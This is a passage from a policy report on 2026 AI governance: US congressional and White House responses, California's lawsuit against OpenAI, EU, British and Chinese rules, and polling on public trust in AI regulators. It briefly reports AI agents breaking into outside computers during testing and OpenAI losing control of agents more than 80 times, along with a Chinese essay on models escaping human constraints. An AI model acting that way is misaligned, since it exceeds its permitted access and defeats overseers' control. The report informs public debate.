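Trump answered on 14 September with a post calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought rules that could bankrupt them. That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false. In another post that day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, The Straits Times reported. The White House Accord followed on 29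 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned.

Trump's tone has varied since then. In mid-October he accepted that AI needs some oversight, according to Kommersant's *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026). Early in November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", and two weeks later he said in Shenzhen that "we have to be very careful". None of these remarks came with a binding safety rule for companies. The White House had sent Congress a framework for AI legislation in March, but the Associated Press lists its aims as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and educating Americans about AI, with no mention of loss of control.

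Members of Congress responded to the warnings with proposals, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that no bill had enough support to advance. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota but had not published it, and he wondered aloud whether the bill would get "any traction". A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterm elections was essentially gone.

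In the House, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. The House left for six weeks anyway. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that bills carrying most of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's wider AI package had passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House. The safety rules were in the FRONTIER Act, which was before a different committee. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow," hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a vote in December.

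### After the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities from January at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

House Republicans and Democrats have since formed an AI safety caucus of more than two dozen members, partly to help Congress respond quickly when an AI system goes wrong. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to let states keep stricter laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, so the bill could lose its Republican author. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before he joins his party's House leadership in January.

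Old obstacles to legislation remain. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. By 4 December, legislators had not agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill or whether federal rules should override state ones.

The US government acted faster that autumn on the danger from China. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to be a Chinese asset. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The department may have been planning its rule before the report appeared, but the episode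 suggests that American officials find it easier to make binding rules about AI to counter China than to address the dangers of AI itself.

### California goes to court

California took the strongest public action against OpenAI over the break-in. On 16 November, 17 weeks after the company's disclosure, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for endangering the public and for making misleading statements about safety. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

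The suit has already made new information public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these self-reported cases were attacks on outsiders. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has found. That may be true, but it is a better reason to sue the other labs too than to drop this suit.

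Bonta's two claims rest on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. California could therefore act without waiting for a law designed for frontier AI, but the penalties show the limits of this approach. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be

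80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from unlawful conduct. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter most. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain responded to the warnings of 2023 by building expertise. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, the first national body of its kind. A new government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, but more than two years later the institute still depends on companies to give it access.

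The European Union has the strongest binding rules, but it did not write most of them in response to a warning. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models during negotiations and reached a deal in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Even with a law already under way, nearly four years passed between ChatGPT's release and the first day the Commission could fine a frontier company.

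The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire. They were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

China regulated chatbots faster than either. Its binding rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. But they mostly concern what a chatbot may tell the public, which the Communist Party already cared about. The Chinese cabinet's legislative plans included a general AI law in 2023 and 2024, but not in 2025.

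On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

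Neither the essay nor the plan is a law, and China has shelved a plan for a law before. But seven weeks earlier, Trump had justified inaction partly by writing that President Xi Jinping had just said China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in AI's way. That argument will be harder to make if Chinese officials go ahead with safety standards.

### Whether haste would be a mistake

Slow action is a failure only if faster action would have been better. Johnson said in September that if Congress "just races in" with an emergency session, the United States will lose to China. In 2023 and 2024 Amodei wanted only disclosure rules because nobody yet knew enough to write good safety rules.

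Two episodes support them. The EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk uses partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. When the Commerce Department acted in a hurry in June, it cut off everyone, including hospitals, companies and allied governments, over a weakness that it and Anthropic resolved in less than three weeks.

But haste is a greater problem for some rules than for others. A law that lists the tests a model must pass could soon be out of date, but a duty to report break-ins would not have that problem, and Congress has not passed that either. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. He thinks Congress is repeating its mistake with social media, when it waited for documented harm before acting. Johnson's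 warning about an emergency session in September also cannot explain a failure to pass something by the following summer. Amodei decided in June 2026 that it was time to stop waiting, so anyone who still uses his old argument has to explain what further evidence they need.

### When a crisis leads to lasting rules

Chatham House, a London research institute, has studied why some crises lead to lasting rules. It compared the financial crisis of 2008, COVID-19 and WannaCry, a malicious program that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It concluded that four things matter: how people frame the event, whose authority to act is accepted, whether institutions for carrying out a decision already exist, and whether the main players' incentives line up. It also warned that the chance to make such rules passes as attention moves on or powerful interests regroup.

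Government action in 2026 depended partly on which institutions and legal powers already existed. Officials used existing powers, such as export controls and California's consumer law, but nothing happened where Congress would have had to create a new one. The response to the Chernobyl disaster followed the same pattern. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could host talks, and within five months of the disaster governments adopted a binding convention on reporting nuclear accidents.

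The other conditions were mostly missing. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do, while the president called the danger a hoax. No American body had accepted authority over frontier AI, and companies disagreed about what they wanted. Chatham House also thinks that lasting international rules are most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally. The break-ins did little damage, and people could blame them on one company.

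The WannaCry cyberattack may be the closest precedent for a serious AI incident. It cost Britain's health service £92 million and led the government to centralise its response to cyberattacks, but it produced very little international regulation. If AI follows that pattern, the next serious incident will lead to reforms in the country it hits but few elsewhere.

Three cases are too few to establish a theory, and it is easy to explain any outcome afterwards with four such broad factors. The account is more useful for deciding what to prepare. Chatham House recommends building up AI safety institutes and agreeing on emergency procedures before a crisis, because governments rarely manage to create them during one.

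### Two readings of the same record

The table sets the main American warnings beside what followed them. It does not show that each warning caused the response next to it.

| Warning | What followed | Time between | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 7 months | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Trump's executive order, 2 June | 8 weeks | No |
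| Amazon's report on Fable 5, 2026 | Export controls, 12 June | Not public | Yes, for 18 days |
| OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, 21 July | Two House bills, 23 July | 2 days | Not unless they pass |
| The same disclosure | California's lawsuit, 16 November | 17 weeks | Only if a court orders changes |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | White House Accord, 29 September | 3 weeks | No |

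Sceptics point to the last column. In nearly four years of warnings, the federal government has twice imposed binding safety requirements on frontier companies and withdrawn them both times. It also weakened its response to Mythos when the industry objected. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," but sceptics think 2026 had several such moments and Congress still did nothing.

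Optimists point to how quickly American states have acted. None had a frontier safety law in 2023, and now three do. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and the states were putting pressure on Congress. Solender notes that the two parties work together most often during crises. For example, Congress passed its first major gun safety law in decades in June 2022, about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. But many earlier shootings had not led to such a law, so pessimists could cite this example too.

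The absence of a federal law so far says less than it seems to, because even optimists would not have expected one so soon. Suppose an optimist had given Congress a 10% chance of passing a safety law between OpenAI's disclosure in July and early December, and a sceptic had given it 2%. Then no law was 90% likely on one view and 98% likely on the other. Someone who began evenly divided should now give the sceptic's view a probability of

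0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90) ≈ 0.52.

The end of 2027 would be a better test. Suppose the optimist gives a law a 60% chance of passing by then, the sceptic gives it 10%, and we start out thinking each is equally likely to be right. Another failure to pass one would raise the probability that the sceptic is right to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.40), or about 69%. These numbers are invented. A sceptic could also fairly start counting in 2023, which would make the record look worse.

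Until January 2029, a federal AI safety law will need either Trump's acceptance or enough Republican votes in Congress to override his veto. Senate Democrats have 56 seats, so they need four Republicans to bring most bills to a vote. That seems achievable, since Hawley and several others already support some kind of AI law. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each house, which means 11 of the 44 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans, even if every Democrat voted in favour.

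## Whom the public trusts to manage AI

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI, and most doubt that it will regulate it well. Polls have repeatedly found both majorities, but their size depends heavily on how the question is worded, as do answers about who else might be in charge.

### RAND's two questions

In March and April 2025 the research institute RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10. The question described these systems as rivaling or exceeding human abilities, and suggested the US government or a non-profit as possible overseers.

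RAND then asked about such systems, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" People could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above. More people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Of those who chose another option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

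Americans who answered "none of the above" may be undecided or may distrust everyone on the list, though Sargent and colleagues treat the answer as having no opinion. Managing and operating AI is also a different job from regulating it, so a person could want the government to inspect AI companies without wanting it to run their models.

People who cared more about oversight were more drawn to international arrangements. With each extra point they gave to its importance, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by a factor of

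e^0.208 ≈ 1.23,

after the researchers adjusted for age, income, sex and views on American and Chinese leadership in AI. Someone who answered 10 instead of 5 would therefore have odds about 2.8 times as high. The odds of choosing private firms fell by about 9% per point. People who worried more about China leading in AI leaned towards the US government and American firms, but those who cared more about American leadership were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above".

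### How the options change the answer

Independent experts, whom RAND did not offer as an option, came first in two other surveys. One was Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where people could choose up to three regulators. The other was a very large survey that YouGov carried out for Anthropic (2026). As an AI company, Anthropic has an obvious interest in the subject, but people in its survey trusted AI companies less than any other institution on the list.

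In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll by the polling firm Verasight, respondents choosing between the government and the companies favoured the government by three to one. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, a poll by Just Capital, a group that rates companies' behaviour, offered more options, and none of them received as much as a quarter of the answers.

| Poll of Americans | Question | Main answers |
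|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November–December 2025, 51,993 people | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, AI companies 15% |
| Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 people | Who should have the final say when government and companies disagree about safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Just Capital, August 2026, 1,000 people | Who should monitor AI safety? | A federal agency like the one for food and drugs 23%, industry coalition 18%, international board 13%, not sure 20% |
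| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international body 21%, none 17% |

A small change in wording can matter even within one poll. Verasight found that 80% of respondents would let the federal government block an AI system "found to pose a risk", but only 49% would give the government the final say in a dispute with a company. In the first question, someone has already settled whether the system is dangerous, which is usually what such a dispute is about. Verasight ran the poll a week after the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's newest models. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

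People can also want both government and industry to manage AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports Gallup results from questions that allowed more than one answer. 54% wanted the government to write rules for AI companies, 53% wanted companies to agree on shared rules, and only 16% wanted each company to write its own. For safety tests, 72% wanted independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves.

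The University of Georgia conducted the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) about a week after companies signed the White House Accord. Nearly 70% of the 1,000 likely Georgia voters surveyed said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. Among Republicans, 61% said so, which suggests that opposition to the president doesn't fully explain the support for government rules.

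YouGov asked Britons who bears the most responsibility when an AI system under test breaks into another organisation's computers. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose its researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the organisation whose systems were breached. When asked what should be done, more respondents favoured making companies legally liable for the damage (64%) and stricter government regulation of testing (61%) than self-regulation (24%).

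### Wanting rules from a government they doubt

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 67% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). At least 26% must have doubted both, since the two figures add up to 126%.

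The people who want regulation and the people who doubt the government could in principle be different people. Anthropic's survey shows that they mostly are not. In it, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Even if everyone who trusted the government also wanted it involved, that leaves

71% − 20% = 51%

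who wanted it involved without trusting it. "Involved" is a weak word, though. Anthropic also asked about eight specific areas, and only in privacy and child safety did a majority want the government to play more than a minimal role.

People can consistently want the government to manage AI and expect it to do the job badly, unless they think its rules would do more harm than having none. Some may think so, since 27% of Americans in a 2025 survey of all 50 states thought federal regulation would go too far, compared with 41% who thought it would not go far enough. But many people who doubt the government seem to think it does too little. In an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October 2026, two thirds said it was not doing enough to regulate AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

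People also seem to judge the need for AI rules separately from the quality of their government. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report on a December 2025 survey experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. Those who trusted their government were no more likely than others to say that AI requires regulation, but those who saw AI as risky were.

Lundgren and Tallberg then showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals promoted either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it promoted safety instead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely when it put governments in charge instead of firms. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation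 by firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. The public may therefore care much more about what the rules are for than about who makes them. None of the proposals was specifically about frontier models, so opinion on those could differ.

### Trust in other countries

Americans have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. On average, 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The United States had the lowest share at 31%, just below Japan at 32%, and Singapore had the highest at 81%. Britain was also well below average at 39%.

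But that spring Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The two pollsters used different samples and wording, so the 13-point gap between their results may have little to do with what Americans think. Pew's figures of 47% in 2025 and 67% in 2026 also don't establish a 20-point rise in distrust, because the 2026 question asked about degrees of confidence.

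Pew also found that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Most frontier AI companies are American, so much of the world depends on the US government to regulate them, even though it did not elect that government and mostly does not trust it to do so effectively.

### How stable these opinions are

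Public support for AI oversight is long-standing and fairly steady. A survey by the research centre GovAI (2019) found that 82% of Americans thought robots or AI should be carefully managed. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that 66% wanted more regulation, up from 60% in December 2025.

Trust in particular institutions changes much more easily. In the GovAI survey, Americans trusted technology companies more than the government to manage AI. In Anthropic's survey seven years later, the federal government was slightly ahead, though the questions differed. Trust in the government also depends heavily on who is in office, so a new president could shift it without changing any rules on AI. Pew found that between 2024 and 2026, as Trump replaced Biden, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61%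 among Republicans.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, found a similar reversal in confidence that AI itself would act in the public interest. Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% in less than two years, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. But 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation, so support for regulation seems to depend less on party than confidence in AI does.

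However, many of these opinions are not deeply informed. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, about the same as guessing. People can also want conflicting things. RAND found that 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, people who had to choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control preferred coordination by only 49% to 41%. A politician can probably support "more regulation" safely but could lose voters over a treaty that limits American companies.

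AI has also become more important to voters, but it is still far from their top priority. Navigator Research found that 21% of Americans put AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress in October 2026, three times as many as in December 2025. By comparison, 61% included the cost of living.

### Consent without trust

Public distrust weakens the companies' case for managing AI more than the government's, because an elected government keeps its legal authority even over citizens who dislike it, and those citizens can vote it out.

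That remedy is weaker when voters distrust the alternative too. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from just before the White House Accord. About 80% thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about 40% trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of those in each party thought their own side was better equipped to handle it. Someone who voted for a new Congress in November may have wanted action on AI without expecting the winners to provide it.

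Sargent and colleagues warn that people may resist even a technically sound system of oversight if they distrust the institution in charge. Legislators could reduce the need for trust by letting outsiders check what companies and officials do. In Verasight's poll, 89% of respondents supported making companies publish safety test results, and the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The question offered no neutral answer, which probably raised both figures, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such large majorities.

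Handing the decision to independent experts would still leave the problem of consent, because in practice a government or the companies would have to choose the experts and give them power. People who tell pollsters they trust independent experts may not have in mind the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, whom developers would choose themselves. Experts may also be popular partly because they have not yet had to block a product that people like.

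### What citizens say after four days

A poll records what people think before they have heard much about a subject. A citizens' assembly brings together a small group, chosen partly by lot, to question experts, debate and write recommendations. Rose (2026) argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that involving the public in this way could help institutions regain lost legitimacy.

One such assembly met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 said they could spare four days. The organisers drew 40 people from that group, weighting the draw so that the assembly would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

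Swiss respondents to the questionnaire answered much like people elsewhere, except that they trusted their authorities more. 57% had high trust in universities to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. When asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, 17% chose independent bodies and 6% chose the companies, while 27% did not know.

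The 40 members spent the first weekend choosing issues and hearing from experts and two members of parliament. On the second, they wrote 20 proposals and voted on them. They asked for a federal office for AI, new legislation, and an independent body to audit whether AI providers and users follow ethical standards. They also wanted a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. After four days of discussion, they still wanted both a public authority and an independent check, as many people in the polls do.

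None of the proposals specifies who could stop a dangerous model or what evidence they would need. The members were also volunteers, and a centre for AI research organised the event and supplied its main expert speaker. On average, members left with a more favourable view of AI. This may be because they had learned more about it, and they rated the organisers as highly neutral, but different speakers might have had a different effect.

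The Swiss government did not ask for the proposals and does not have to answer them. An assembly that a parliament requests would have a better chance of influencing the law. An Irish parliamentary committee called for a national citizens' assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
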